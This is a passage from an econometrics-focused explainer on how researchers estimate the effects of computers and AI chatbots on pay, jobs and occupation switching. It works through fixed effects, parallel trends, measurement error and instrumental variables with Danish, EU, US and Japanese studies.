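*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) used a newer wave of the German survey, from 1998/99. With all the tools in one equation, the pencil premium had fallen to 0.003 log points, but the computer premium was 0.146. With detailed controls for workers, their tasks, their employers and their occupations, computer users still earned about 8% more. Spitz-Oener speculates that computer users, unlike pencil users, had moved towards analytical and interactive tasks, such as planning and negotiating, which pay better.

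This makes it harder to treat computers and pencils as interchangeable, but it provides little evidence on whether selection into computer use had gone away. Between 53 and 66% of workers used a pencil in the three earlier surveys, compared with 92% in 1998/99. Spitz-Oener also notes that pencil users had come to include more mechanics, electricians and nurses. When nearly everyone uses a pencil, pencil use no longer identifies office workers and is no longer a useful placebo. Sitting down at work, which is still more common in offices, carried a premium of 0.065 log points in the same equation.

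Spitz-Oener has two objections to studies that follow the same workers over time. The first is that these studies remove the influence of unmeasured skill only if the reward for that skill stays constant. If the reward rises while skilled people are getting computers, their pay will grow faster even if computers have no effect on it. The objection is sound, but it implies that the studies' estimates are too high, so it does not help to defend a large premium. DiNardo and Pischke had already suggested it as a reason British panel estimates were higher than French ones, since pay inequality had widened in Britain but not in France.

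The other objection is that employers rarely cut wages. A worker who gets a pay rise for using a computer may keep it after they stop using one, which would make the estimated return too small. If computers raise pay by 10% and nobody's pay falls when they stop using one, the estimate will be 5% when equal numbers of people start and stop. In the British data, 19% started and 4% stopped, which would give an estimate of about 7.8%.

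So rigid wages could hide part of a real premium. But they could reduce a 10% effect to the French figure of 2% only if people giving up computers outnumbered those starting by four or five to one. That seems very unlikely while computer use was growing.

### Computers can change the pay of people who don't use them

In a different criticism, which Spitz-Oener summarises, the economist Kevin Lang argued that computers can change the wage structure without employers paying anyone for using them. Suppose computers make engineers more valuable by taking over routine calculations. Firms would compete for engineers, and pay would rise for all of them, including those without a computer. Comparing engineers who use computers with those who don't would show no difference in pay, although computers had raised the pay of both groups.

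Krueger had set aside spillovers such as the effect of a secretary's computer on the boss. In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997) looked for the wider effect by comparing industries. They suggest that computers may explain 30 to 50% of the acceleration in demand for more-skilled workers since 1970. This estimate does not depend on a wage premium for individual users, so it could be true even if DiNardo and Pischke were right about the premium.

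Comparing industries does not remove the selection problem, because industries that were already hiring more skilled workers may also have bought more computers. Handel adds that nearly half of the growth in American wage inequality between 1979 and 1993 took place from 1981 to 1983, before most workers had computers, so the timing fits poorly with the idea that computers caused it.

### A computer giveaway

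None of these researchers controlled who got a computer. In 2006 a project at Butte College, a community college in northern California, gave refurbished computers to 141 students chosen at random from 286 applicants. All were new full-time students receiving financial aid. Fairlie and Bahr (2018), in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings, employment and college enrollment*, followed both groups for seven years through state earnings records.

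The computers did improve skills. After almost two years, two-thirds of the students offered one rated their computer skills as very good or excellent, compared with half of the others. But Fairlie and Bahr found no evidence that the computers raised earnings. Over the seven years, students offered one earned an average of $2,640 a quarter, compared with $2,808 for the others. After adjusting for background characteristics, the difference was −$254, with a 95% confidence interval from −$937 to $429.

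The top of that interval is 15% of the control group's average earnings, so the experiment could not rule out even the upper end of Krueger's range. Krueger also studied computer use at work, while these students received computers for their homes. Some students already owned a computer, and others in the control group soon acquired one, which would have reduced any difference in earnings.

Fairlie and Bahr also compared computer owners with non-owners in a national survey. Among people aged 18 to 34 with some college education or a two-year degree, owners earned about $750 more a quarter after adjusting for education, home ownership and other characteristics. Matching each owner with similar non-owners raised the figure to about $950. Both estimates are well above the experiment's upper limit of $429, and Fairlie and Bahr think selection may be inflating them. The experiment and the survey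 estimates do not measure exactly the same effect, though, because the giveaway only widened the difference in computer access between its two groups, whereas the survey estimates come from comparing people who had a computer with people who had none.

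## What do fixed effects remove, and what do they leave?

When the French study of computers compared workers with their own past, its estimate of the wage premium fell from 15 to 20% to about 2%. Economists call this method worker fixed effects. Each worker gets a separate intercept, which absorbs everything about that person that stays constant over time. Researchers also use fixed effects for occupations or countries, with a separate intercept for each one. These work even when a survey reaches each worker only once, but they remove much less selection.

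### What each kind subtracts

Let Yᵢ be the pay of worker i, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the worker uses AI and 0 otherwise. With fixed effects for occupations, the equation is

Yᵢ = αₒ + βAᵢ + uᵢ

Here αₒ is the intercept for the worker's occupation, β is the effect of AI use, and uᵢ is everything else that affects this worker's pay. Subtracting the occupation's average from both sides gives

Yᵢ − average Y = β(Aᵢ − average A) + (uᵢ − average u)

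The intercept αₒ has cancelled, which removes everything that members of the occupation share, such as its usual pay and its exposure to AI. The worker's own uᵢ remains. If the most able accountants are the ones who use AI, the estimate will be too high, even if the researcher uses narrower occupation categories. Country fixed effects have the same limit, since they remove differences between countries such as Denmark and Bosnia but leave differences between workers within each country.

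Fixed effects for workers need at least two observations of each person:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βAᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

The intercept αᵢ now belongs to the worker, and λₜ captures whatever changes for everyone over time, such as inflation. Subtracting an earlier observation from a later one gives

ΔYᵢ = Δλ + βΔAᵢ + Δuᵢ

Subtracting a worker's earlier observation from a later one removes αᵢ, and with it ability, schooling and any other lasting trait. A cross-section has only one observation per worker, so this subtraction is impossible. Giving each worker a separate intercept would fit that observation perfectly and leave no variation from which to estimate β.

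When nobody uses AI at first and some people use it later, this method amounts to difference-in-differences, which subtracts the average change among non-users from the average change among users. The table gives a hypothetical example with eight workers, in which AI has no effect on pay.

| Hourly pay in kroner | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who use AI (3 workers) | 330 | 345 | 15 |
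| Developers who don't (1 worker) | 300 | 315 | 15 |
| Clerks who use AI (1 worker) | 230 | 245 | 15 |
| Clerks who don't (3 workers) | 200 | 215 | 15 |

In 2024 the four users earn 320 kroner on average and the four non-users 240, a gap of 80. Occupation fixed effects reduce the gap to 30 by removing the part that comes from developers using AI more than clerks do. Worker fixed effects reduce it to zero.

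Now suppose that the four users were promoted in 2023, got a 10-kroner raise for it, and started using AI to handle their new duties. Their pay rises by 25 kroner and everyone else's by 15, so difference-in-differences gives an "effect" of 10 kroner, although AI still has no effect on pay. A promotion is not a constant trait, so it stays in Δuᵢ. The method works only if users' and non-users' pay would have changed by the same amount on average without AI, an assumption known as parallel trends.

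### The Danish earnings results

Humlum and Vestergaard combined both kinds of fixed effects. They linked their late-2024 survey of workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly payroll records running to December 2024. In compact form, their main equation is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜXᵢ + βₜAᵢ + εᵢₜ

Y is the logarithm of a worker's earnings in month t, and αᵢ is the worker's own intercept. X contains occupation, age, gender and potential experience. λₜ can change every month, so each occupation and age group can follow its own earnings path. A is 1 for anyone who had used a chatbot for work by the time of the survey, and εᵢₜ is the remainder.

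A has the same value in every month, so the worker's intercept absorbs any constant gap between users and non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard set βₜ to zero for November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Every other βₜ measures how much the gap in month t differs from the gap in November 2022, among people in the same occupation with similar characteristics.

They compared two groups of users with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots. Without worker fixed effects, users with an encouraging employer earned about 9% more than these non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. The payroll records show that both gaps existed before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and did not change noticeably afterwards. A study with a single round of data could easily present these gaps as earnings gains from using AI. The monthly estimates rule out changes larger than 3%, and pooling the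 months rules out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), gave a bound of 1%, but its payroll records ended in June 2024.

Many people who have "ever used" a chatbot barely use one, which could explain an average effect of zero. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore looked separately at daily users, people who had started by late 2023, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and people with new AI-related tasks. None of these groups showed a detectable change in earnings. Neither did any of the 11 occupations, although those estimates have much wider margins of error.

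They also compared all workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with all other workers, so that the comparison did not depend on workers' own choices. Encouraged workers were 36 percentage points more likely to have used a chatbot, and their earnings and hours did not diverge from the others' either. This is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. If using a chatbot raised pay by 2%, a 36-point difference in use would raise the encouraged group's relative pay by only about 0.7%. The comparison also still involves selection, because employers choose whether to encourage chatbot use.

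### If users' pay was already growing faster

Nobody can observe what users would have earned after 2022 without chatbots, so researchers usually check for parallel trends in the years before. In the Danish records, users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than non-users'. If that difference were, for illustration, half a percentage point a year and it continued, the comparison would overstate chatbots' effect on earnings by one percentage point after two years.

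The pooled equation deals with this by including a separate linear trend for users. It estimates one average effect for 2023 and one for 2024. The 2% bound comes from this equation.

Including a separate trend can also remove part of a real effect that builds up gradually. Suppose chatbots raised users' pay by an amount that grew steadily from zero in November 2022 to 4% in December 2024. The effect would average 3.1% over 2024. In the pooled equation, applied to monthly data starting in January 2021, the trend would absorb part of that growth, and the estimate would be about 1.9%. The estimate would also be too low if users' faster growth would have faded in 2022 anyway, because the equation subtracts its continuation. The monthly estimates avoid both problems because they include no such trend, but they leave in whatever remains of users' earlier faster growth. It is somewhat reassuring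 that the two versions agree, since each has a different weakness.

Most studies have no visible pre-trend to correct, and researchers take that as evidence for parallel trends. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) showed that this evidence can be weak. Roth examined 12 papers from leading economics journals that plotted estimates for the periods before and after an event. Only one reported a joint test of all the pre-event estimates, and none reported how large a pre-trend its data could rule out.

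Roth then simulated data as precise as each paper's, adding a steady difference in trends just large enough for the usual check to detect half the time. In the worst case, the resulting bias was larger than the paper's reported effect, and a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 24% of the time.

With one period before the event, one baseline period and one period after, a steady trend moves the earlier and later estimates away from zero by the same distance, in opposite directions. If the two estimates are equally precise, a trend that goes undetected half the time will also produce a false "effect" half the time, ten times the nominal error rate of 5%.

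Studies that pass the check can be more biased, on average, than studies overall. Suppose users' pay is already rising relative to non-users' pay, and random noise makes the users' baseline figure too low. The rise before the baseline then looks smaller, which makes the study more likely to pass, and the rise after it looks larger, which adds to the bias. If the noise is independent and equally variable in all three periods, and the check catches the trend half the time, the average bias is about a fifth larger among studies that pass than among all studies. In one case in Roth's simulations, the extra bias in the first period after the event was as large as the original bias.

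More data help, but perhaps less than one would hope. In simulations for *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a joint test with a sample size of 1,000 detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022) also points out that even perfectly parallel trends before an event do not guarantee parallel trends afterwards, a problem that no sample size can remove. In the example above, the users promoted in 2023 had shown no pre-trend.

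One response is to require evidence that the earlier trends were nearly parallel. An ordinary pre-trend test assumes that the trends are parallel unless the data contradict this, so noisy data help a study pass. Under the tests in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023), a study passes only if its data show that any earlier difference was negligible. The paper applies these tests to data from a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky and concludes that the study's estimated effects might come from trend differences too small for the traditional tests to detect.

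Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, do not assume that trends are exactly parallel. They limit how much the violations after treatment can differ from those before it, then calculate which effects remain possible. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data would narrow the effect only to a range.

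Suppose that users' and non-users' pay had never drifted apart by more than half a percentage point a year before ChatGPT. If the later drift could be no faster, an estimate of zero after two years would be compatible with effects from −1 to 1%, before allowing for sampling error. If it could be up to twice as fast, the range would be −2 to 2%. Researchers still have to choose the limit, but the method makes their choice explicit, so readers can disagree with it. Humlum and Vestergaard do not report such bounds.

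### The workers who had already left

Fixed effects cannot correct for workers missing from the Danish comparison of users and non-users. The 2024 survey invited people who worked in one of the 11 occupations in June of that year. A customer service agent who lost their job to a chatbot in 2023 and left the occupation would not have received an invitation.

If 100 equally paid workers take up chatbots, and five lose their jobs as a result while the other 95 earn the same as before, average earnings across the original group fall by 5%. A survey of those still in the occupation would find no change. Similarly, the finding that users' employment held steady is weak evidence about job losses because everyone in the sample had a job in June 2024.

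The workplace results partly fill this gap, because the payroll records also cover colleagues who never answered the survey, including those who have since left. Humlum and Vestergaard took people who had been at the same workplace from January 2021 to November 2022 and tracked them even if they later moved. Where the employer later encouraged chatbots, these workers' hours changed no differently from those of similar workers elsewhere, and they were no more likely to leave their original occupations. But a workplace could enter the survey only if it had workers in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so a firm that had closed its whole customer service department might be missing.

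### Did adopting workplaces shrink?

Total hours changed similarly at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and at other workplaces, and the estimates rule out differences larger than 2%. Monthly rates of hiring and departure also stayed level, to within 0.5% of employment. The results held when Humlum and Vestergaard used colleagues' reports to measure encouragement.

Humlum and Vestergaard paid particular attention to workers aged 22 to 25, whose share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%, between October 2022 and December 2024. At the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the estimates rule out any additional change of more than a third of a point. Even if all of these workplaces had seen the largest fall consistent with the estimates, this would explain only about 0.14 points of the decline. They acknowledge that this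 comparison would miss employers that held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

Newer Danish evidence looks different. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used an official survey to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm departed from it. Relative to similar firms without AI, adopters' employment was about 6% below their own trend after two years and 11% below it by late 2025. Firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff accounted for the entire gap, which came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and wages did not change.

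After two years, Bonin and colleagues find a 6% shortfall, while Humlum and Vestergaard rule out one above 2%. The two studies measure slightly different things. Bonin and colleagues compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, while many workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison group used chatbots without encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard also invited all the relevant workers at most of the workplaces they selected, so large workplaces supplied more of the survey answers. A decline confined to small firms could easily be hard to detect in this sample.

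Bonin and colleagues say they are not estimating a causal effect, because a firm may decide on AI and on staffing as parts of one strategy. A firm fixed effect cannot remove a strategy that the firm adopted in 2023. Controlling for the firm's own trend does not remove it either, and assumes that growth in 2021 and 2022 would have continued in a straight line for three more years. If future adopters had hired unusually fast after the pandemic, they would have fallen below that line once hiring returned to normal. Adopters and non-adopters both stayed close to their trends before 2023, but this is partly because the researchers fitted the trends to those years.

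### Do chatbots lead people into new occupations?

Humlum and Vestergaard found one outcome in the payroll records that did change with chatbot use. They tracked each worker's monthly hours in the occupation that worker held in December 2024. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the increase in these hours was larger among users than non-users by about 4% of a full-time job, so more of the users had entered that occupation during the period.

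The two groups had moved in parallel before ChatGPT, and Humlum and Vestergaard take this as a sign of a real effect. It is evidence against one alternative explanation, that restless people both change occupations and try new tools, because users should then have been switching more before 2022 as well.

But the flat pre-trend does not establish that chatbot use led people to switch jobs. Switching may instead have led them to use chatbots. Suppose that people who start an unfamiliar job turn to a chatbot for help. Someone who switched in 2021 would have had no chatbot to use at the time, and little need for one by late 2024. Someone who switched in early 2024 would have needed help and could have used a chatbot to get it. The records would then show what they do now, which is no difference before ChatGPT and a growing difference afterwards.

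A modest amount of reverse causality can produce a gap in occupation switching between chatbot users and non-users. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 workers changed occupation after ChatGPT's launch for reasons unrelated to AI, and that 73% of these switchers use chatbots, compared with 63% of the other 900. That makes 640 users, or 64%, the same share as in the Danish survey. Of these users, 73 (11.4%) switched occupation, compared with 27 (7.5%) of the 360 non-users, a difference of 3.9 percentage points that chatbots did not cause.

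Humlum and Vestergaard recognise both possibilities, but in their formal model the influence runs only from the new occupation to the chatbot.

The other details do not settle the question either. The pooled equation gives smaller figures because users' own trend absorbs part of any gradual change, and in it the difference is 1.3% for all users and 4.1% for daily users. Daily use might make it easier to move, but newcomers might also need help every day. The link is strongest among IT support specialists and absent among teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of prior education. Chatbots cannot replace that education, so this pattern fits the idea that they help people into jobs with lower barriers. But an occupation that is hard to enter will also have few newcomers looking for help.

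Earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. This difference does not isolate the effect of chatbots, because the comparison group includes people who stayed in their occupation, and people often change occupation for better pay. The relevant comparison would be with non-users who also changed occupation.

Knowing when each person first used a chatbot would help more, but the survey does not record this. A stronger test would start with people who were still in their old occupations in the 2023 survey and check whether those already using chatbots were more likely to switch during 2024. Even then, some might have started using a chatbot to prepare for a move they had already planned.

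### Differencing magnifies measurement error

Fixed effects also remove much of the real variation in AI use, because most workers' habits change slowly, but they may leave in place the errors in workers' survey answers.

Suppose that true AI use has a variance of 1 across workers, and that random reporting error adds 0.2. In a cross-section, the regression recovers a share of the true effect equal to the true variance divided by the total:

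1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83

Now suppose that researchers survey the same workers twice. True use has a correlation of 0.8 between the two surveys, and the errors are unrelated. The variance of the change in true use is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. The variance of the change in the error is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The share recovered falls to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.50

Half of any real effect has disappeared. With a correlation of 0.95, four-fifths of it would disappear. So when adding worker fixed effects shrinks an estimate, they may have removed selection, or they may have removed the signal and kept the noise. The French researchers had to allow for this before concluding that computers raised pay by no more than 4%. The loss is smaller if people make the same mistake in both surveys, because that mistake cancels out too.

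Occupation fixed effects can also shrink the estimated effect, though by less. If half of the true variation in AI use is between occupations but none of the reporting error is, comparisons within occupations recover 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, of the effect.

The Danish study avoids most of this problem because hardly anyone used a chatbot at work before November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard could therefore treat earlier use as zero instead of relying on a second error-prone answer. The change in reported use is then the late-2024 answer, with a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.2, so the share recovered returns to 0.83. The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no answers, since a user can err only by saying no. But misreporting would have to be very common to hide an effect well above 2%.

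An error in the timing of adoption also remains. Humlum and Vestergaard count everyone who had used a chatbot by late 2024 as a user from the month ChatGPT launched. Someone who first tried one in the summer of 2024 is therefore misclassified as a user for more than a year and a half, which dilutes any effect, especially in the estimates for 2023. Most ChatGPT users started within a year of its launch, so the dilution should be smaller in 2024.

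The payroll records also contain errors. Survey answers and official records differ on the occupation of 13% of respondents, probably in part because firms often fail to update the occupation code when an employee changes roles. These errors matter little for earnings, but the result on occupation switching depends on the codes. If firms record a new occupation mainly when they hire someone, the payroll data will miss many people who changed roles without changing employers.

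## How can an instrument separate the effect of AI use from the choice to use it?

Worker fixed effects gave the wrong estimate for the four users promoted in 2023, because the promotion raised their pay and led them to start using AI in the same year. Researchers can deal with such cases by using an instrument, a variable that shifts AI use for reasons unrelated to workers' jobs or pay. They estimate the effect of AI from that shift alone and ignore the rest of the variation in AI use, which is most of it.

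### From a difference in use to an effect

Suppose that 2,000 workers have employers who all rent office software from one supplier. The supplier starts adding a chatbot to each contract when it comes up for renewal. Half of the workers are at firms whose contracts happened to renew in January, and half are at firms whose contracts renew in December. A survey that autumn finds the following:

| Contract renewal | Workers | AI users | Workers with new tasks |
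|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| December | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |

The January group has 200 more AI users and 20 more workers with new tasks. If the renewal date affects tasks only by spreading the chatbot, the extra users must account for the extra new tasks:

effect of AI use = difference in outcome / difference in AI use = 2 points / 20 points = 0.10

So using AI raises a worker's chance of new tasks by 10 percentage points. Comparing workers by renewal date rather than by AI use avoids selection bias as long as both groups contain the same mix of keen and reluctant workers.

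An instrument must shift AI use (relevance), affect the outcome only through AI use (the exclusion restriction), and be unrelated to other causes of the outcome. The most credible instrument is a random offer of an AI tool, because chance determines who gets one. Without random offers, researchers have to argue that something else, such as a renewal date, is nearly as arbitrary.

When there are control variables, or the instrument takes many values, researchers usually estimate the effect with two-stage least squares. They first predict each worker's AI use from the instrument and the controls, then relate the outcome to predicted use instead of actual use.

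The method also works when job change leads people to use AI. In the earlier model of reverse causality, Y = βA + u, where Y is job change, A is AI use and u is everything else that changes jobs. Call the instrument Z. Taking the covariance of Z with both sides gives

cov(Z, Y) = β cov(Z, A) + cov(Z, u)

If Z is unrelated to u, the last term is zero, and dividing cov(Z, Y) by cov(Z, A) gives β regardless of how strong the reverse effect is. In the earlier case where AI had no effect, an estimate with a valid instrument would converge to zero, whereas the ordinary regression converged to 0.4.

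### If the instrument has an effect of its own

Now suppose that the renewed contracts also included a scheduling system, which gave new tasks to 1% of workers whether or not they used the chatbot. Only 1 of the 2 points then comes from AI, so the true effect is 1/20, or 0.05. The estimate is still 0.10. The error is

direct effect / effect on AI use = 1 point / 20 points = 0.05

If renewal had raised AI use by only 5 points, the same scheduling system would have caused an error of 0.20, or 20 points, almost as large as the 21-point selection bias in the earlier workforce of 1,000. An instrument that barely changes AI use can therefore bias an estimate about as much as ignoring selection would.

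A bigger survey would not reveal the problem, because the table would look the same with or without the scheduling system. Researchers can look for warning signs, such as a difference in new tasks between the two groups before the chatbot existed, but finding none would not rule out a scheduling system that arrived with the chatbot.

### Whose effect does the ratio measure?

In the example, 30% of workers use AI even without an early renewal, and 50% don't use it even with one. The remaining 20% use it only because their employer's contract renewed in January. Imbens and Angrist showed in a 1994 article that the ratio is the average effect of AI use on this last group, which they called the local average treatment effect. It doesn't directly measure the effect on the 30% who would use AI anyway.

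This result assumes that the instrument does not cause anyone to stop using AI. Some workers might stop using their own chatbot once the employer introduces a monitored one. Suppose that early renewal leads 25% of workers to start using AI and 5% to stop, and that AI raises the chance of new tasks by 10 points for the starters and 30 points for the stoppers. The ratio would then be 0.05, or 5 points, which is lower than the effect on either group.

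In the Roy model from earlier, if encouragement only lowers the barriers to using AI, using it as the instrument would estimate the average gain for the workers who start using AI because of it. That gain is 24 minutes a day, compared with 48 for the original users and 30 for the whole workforce. An instrumented estimate can therefore differ from an ordinary one simply because it describes different people.

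### Weak first stages

Researchers can check relevance in the data, usually with the first-stage F-statistic. For a single instrument, this is the instrument's estimated effect on AI use divided by the standard error of that estimate, then squared. If early renewal raised AI use by an estimated 3 points with a standard error of 1, F would be 9.

The true rise in AI use could then easily be anywhere from 1 to 5 points. If the share of workers with new tasks differed by 0.3 points, the effect of AI could be anywhere from 0.06 (0.3 divided by 5) to 0.30 (0.3 divided by 1), even before allowing for error in the 0.3-point difference.

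A weak instrument also reintroduces selection bias. By chance, the January group might include a few more workers who had taken up AI to cope with changes in their jobs. This imbalance would hardly matter if the instrument raised AI use by 20 points, but it could dominate the ratio if the rise were only 1 point. This is why weak instruments tend to move estimates towards the ordinary, biased ones.

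For years, researchers treated an instrument as strong enough if its first-stage F-statistic was above 10. Lee, McCrary, Moreira and Porter (2022), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, showed that this rule is too lenient for the usual significance tests. With a single instrument, the standard 5% cutoff, an estimate at least 1.96 times its standard error, is reliable only if F is above about 105. When F is 10, the estimate has to be at least 3.43 times its standard error. In a quarter of the specifications they examined, from 61 papers in the *American Economic Review*, the corrected standard errors were at least 49% larger than the conventional ones.

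A simpler way to test whether AI has any effect is to check whether the instrument is related to the outcome. If the exclusion restriction holds and AI has no effect, the two should be unrelated. This check avoids dividing by a weak first-stage estimate.

### Shift-share instruments

Contract dates are rarely available, so many studies build an instrument from a group's existing make-up and a wider change. Suppose that AI adoption rises nationally by 30 points in finance and 10 points in manufacturing. Finance employs 60% of workers in one region and 20% in another, and manufacturing employs the rest. The predicted rise in adoption is

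first region: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 points
second region: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points

The employment shares are measured before the change, and the shifts usually exclude the region in question, so its own decisions do not enter its instrument. But the first region may differ from the second in other ways. Two papers set out different conditions under which these differences do not matter.

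Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Bartik Instruments*, showed that using a shift-share instrument is equivalent to using the shares themselves as instruments, with the shifts determining each share's weight. On this view, researchers have to argue that regions with more finance would otherwise have developed like regions with less. This assumption is close to parallel trends, and checking earlier trends is again a natural test.

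*Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2022) justifies the method by assuming that the shifts, here each industry's rise in AI adoption, are as good as random. Regions that specialize in finance may be growing faster for other reasons, but if chance decides which industries' adoption rises most, some fast-growing industries will get large shifts and others small ones. The resulting errors average out over many industries, but two would be too few.

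The distinction matters for studies that multiply an occupation's exposure by a single event, the release of ChatGPT. These studies have only one shift, so they cannot rely on averaging across many and depend entirely on the argument about shares.

### EU firms and their American peers

Firms that adopt AI may already be better run than firms that don't. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difference using a survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States. They matched each EU firm with American firms of the same sector and size that had similar innovation, investment, management practices and external finance. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as the instrument.

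They estimate that adoption raises labour productivity by 4% and find no loss of employment in the short run. They attribute the gain to more capital per worker rather than to fewer workers. Their definition of adoption includes big data analytics, so the 4% estimate covers more than chatbots.

A rise in productivity at a firm in Lyon can hardly lead similar firms in Ohio to adopt AI, so the design protects well against simple reverse causality, but it protects less well against confounders. An EU firm gets a high value of the instrument because it resembles American firms that use AI. It is therefore often large, innovative or well managed, and each of these traits can raise productivity without AI. The regressions control for country, sector, year and financial variables, but any confounding they miss will be counted as an effect of AI.

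The missed part could be small and still bias the estimate. Between two groups of firms whose predicted adoption differs by 10 percentage points, a 4% effect of adoption implies a productivity difference of only 0.4%. If slightly better management in the higher-adoption group raised productivity by 0.2%, it would account for half of the estimate. The employment result has the same weakness, because well-managed firms tend to grow, and their growth could hide jobs lost to AI.

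### US firms and their universities

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measures AI adoption from the résumés of employees who build AI applications. The data end in 2023, so the results mostly concern AI from before ChatGPT. The instrument is the growth in AI graduates from the universities where a firm has traditionally hired, which does not depend on how the firm looks today. In the paper's example of two financial companies, State Street might hire disproportionately from Boston University, while BNY Mellon might hire more from Wharton. If Boston University then produces more AI graduates, adopting AI becomes relatively cheaper for State Street.

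This is a shift-share design, with past hiring links as the shares and each university's growth in AI graduates as the shift. The instrumented estimates show that AI adoption raises firms' revenue, productivity, profits and employment, and they are about 30% larger than the ordinary regression estimates.

Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to selection. AI adopters tend to be large, profitable firms, which usually grow more slowly than small ones. If this explanation is right, an ordinary comparison of adopters and non-adopters understates AI's effect on firm growth, though one might expect selection to inflate it.

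Measurement error could also explain the extra 30%, because the résumé data miss firms that buy their AI from outside. If random errors of this kind made up 23% of the variation in measured adoption, ordinary estimates would recover only 77% of the true effect, and a valid instrument would give an estimate 30% higher even without any selection. Another possibility is that the instrument raised adoption at firms that had been held back by a shortage of AI staff and had more to gain than most.

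The instrument would most plausibly fail if universities with more AI graduates also produce more or better graduates in related fields. Firms with links to these universities would then also get better software engineers and analysts, and might grow faster even without AI. Causality could also run in reverse if universities expand their AI courses because the firms that usually hire their students want AI graduates.

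Hampole and colleagues also multiplied each firm's predicted AI adoption by the average exposure of each occupation at all other firms. They then compared occupations within the same firm and year, so better graduates who helped the whole firm grow would not affect the comparison. They also allowed each occupation its own national path. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years.

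Here too, the instrumented estimates are larger than the ordinary ones. Hampole and colleagues suggest that firms may develop labour-saving tools for jobs that are hard to fill, which would bias the ordinary estimates. The within-firm result could still be misleading if the new graduates directly replace colleagues in exposed jobs, as when a data scientist takes over a financial analyst's work without building any AI.

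The overall effect on jobs is much smaller than 14.5%. When exposure is concentrated in a few of an occupation's tasks, workers can put more effort into the others, and a one-standard-deviation increase in this concentration raises the occupation's share by about 7.5%. Growth at firms that adopt AI offsets more of the loss.

### Japanese workers' fear of AI

The third application instruments anxiety about losing one's job to AI instead of AI use. *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this anxiety makes people less engaged at work, more inclined to quit or more distressed. Anxious people may be unhappy at work for other reasons, so the researchers used an International Labour Organization index of how far generative AI could automate each occupation. They assigned each of 9,117 workers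 a score based on 20 industries and nine job types.

The table shows the two-stage least squares estimates. Each figure is the change in the outcome for a one-step increase in anxiety on a seven-point scale, with the standard error in brackets. The right-hand column uses a different instrument, a Japanese index of automation by AI and robots.

| Outcome (range of scale) | Generative AI index (F = 58.8) | Automation index (F = 10.3) |
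|---|---|---|
| Work engagement (3–12) | −2.12 (0.32) | −3.31 (0.91) |
| Job satisfaction (1–4) | −0.23 (0.09) | −0.62 (0.20) |
| Meaningfulness of work (1–4) | −1.02 (0.16) | −1.47 (0.45) |
| Wish to quit (1–4) | 0.01 (0.09) | 0.25 (0.13) |
| Doing the bare minimum (5–25) | 0.72 (0.25) | 1.21 (0.50) |
| Psychological distress (0–24) | 0.82 (0.61) | 5.84 (2.04) |

Some of these effects are too large to be credible. A six-step rise in anxiety, from the lowest level to the highest, would reduce engagement by 12.7 points on a scale that spans only 9. With the automation index, the same rise would increase distress by 35 points on a 24-point scale. The effect may not be linear over the full range of anxiety, but estimates this large suggest that the instrument affects the outcomes through channels other than anxiety.

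The first stage shows how this could happen. Exposure ranges from 0.103 for cleaners and other elementary workers in real estate to 0.621 for clerical staff in IT. Across that range, predicted anxiety rises by only 0.41 steps, while predicted engagement falls by 0.86 points. The estimate of −2.12 comes from dividing the fall in engagement by the rise in anxiety, which assumes that anxiety explains the whole fall. But clerical work may be less engaging for reasons unrelated to AI, and dividing by 0.41 makes any such difference about two and a half times larger.

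Yamada and colleagues argue that the index measures what AI could do, regardless of how individual workers feel or whether their firms use it. A worker's mood is therefore unlikely to affect the score, but occupations can still differ in other ways. The researchers control for education and employment status but do not include fixed effects for broad occupations, citing limits in the data.

The sample also included only people who had used AI, which can create a difference between occupations where none existed. Suppose that 10% of workers in every occupation are enthusiasts who always use AI. Among the other workers, 5% of those in low-exposure jobs and 50% of those in high-exposure jobs use it. Enthusiasts would then make up 69% of AI users in low-exposure jobs but only 18% in high-exposure jobs. If enthusiasts are also more engaged at work, exposure would appear to reduce engagement even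 if anxiety had no effect.

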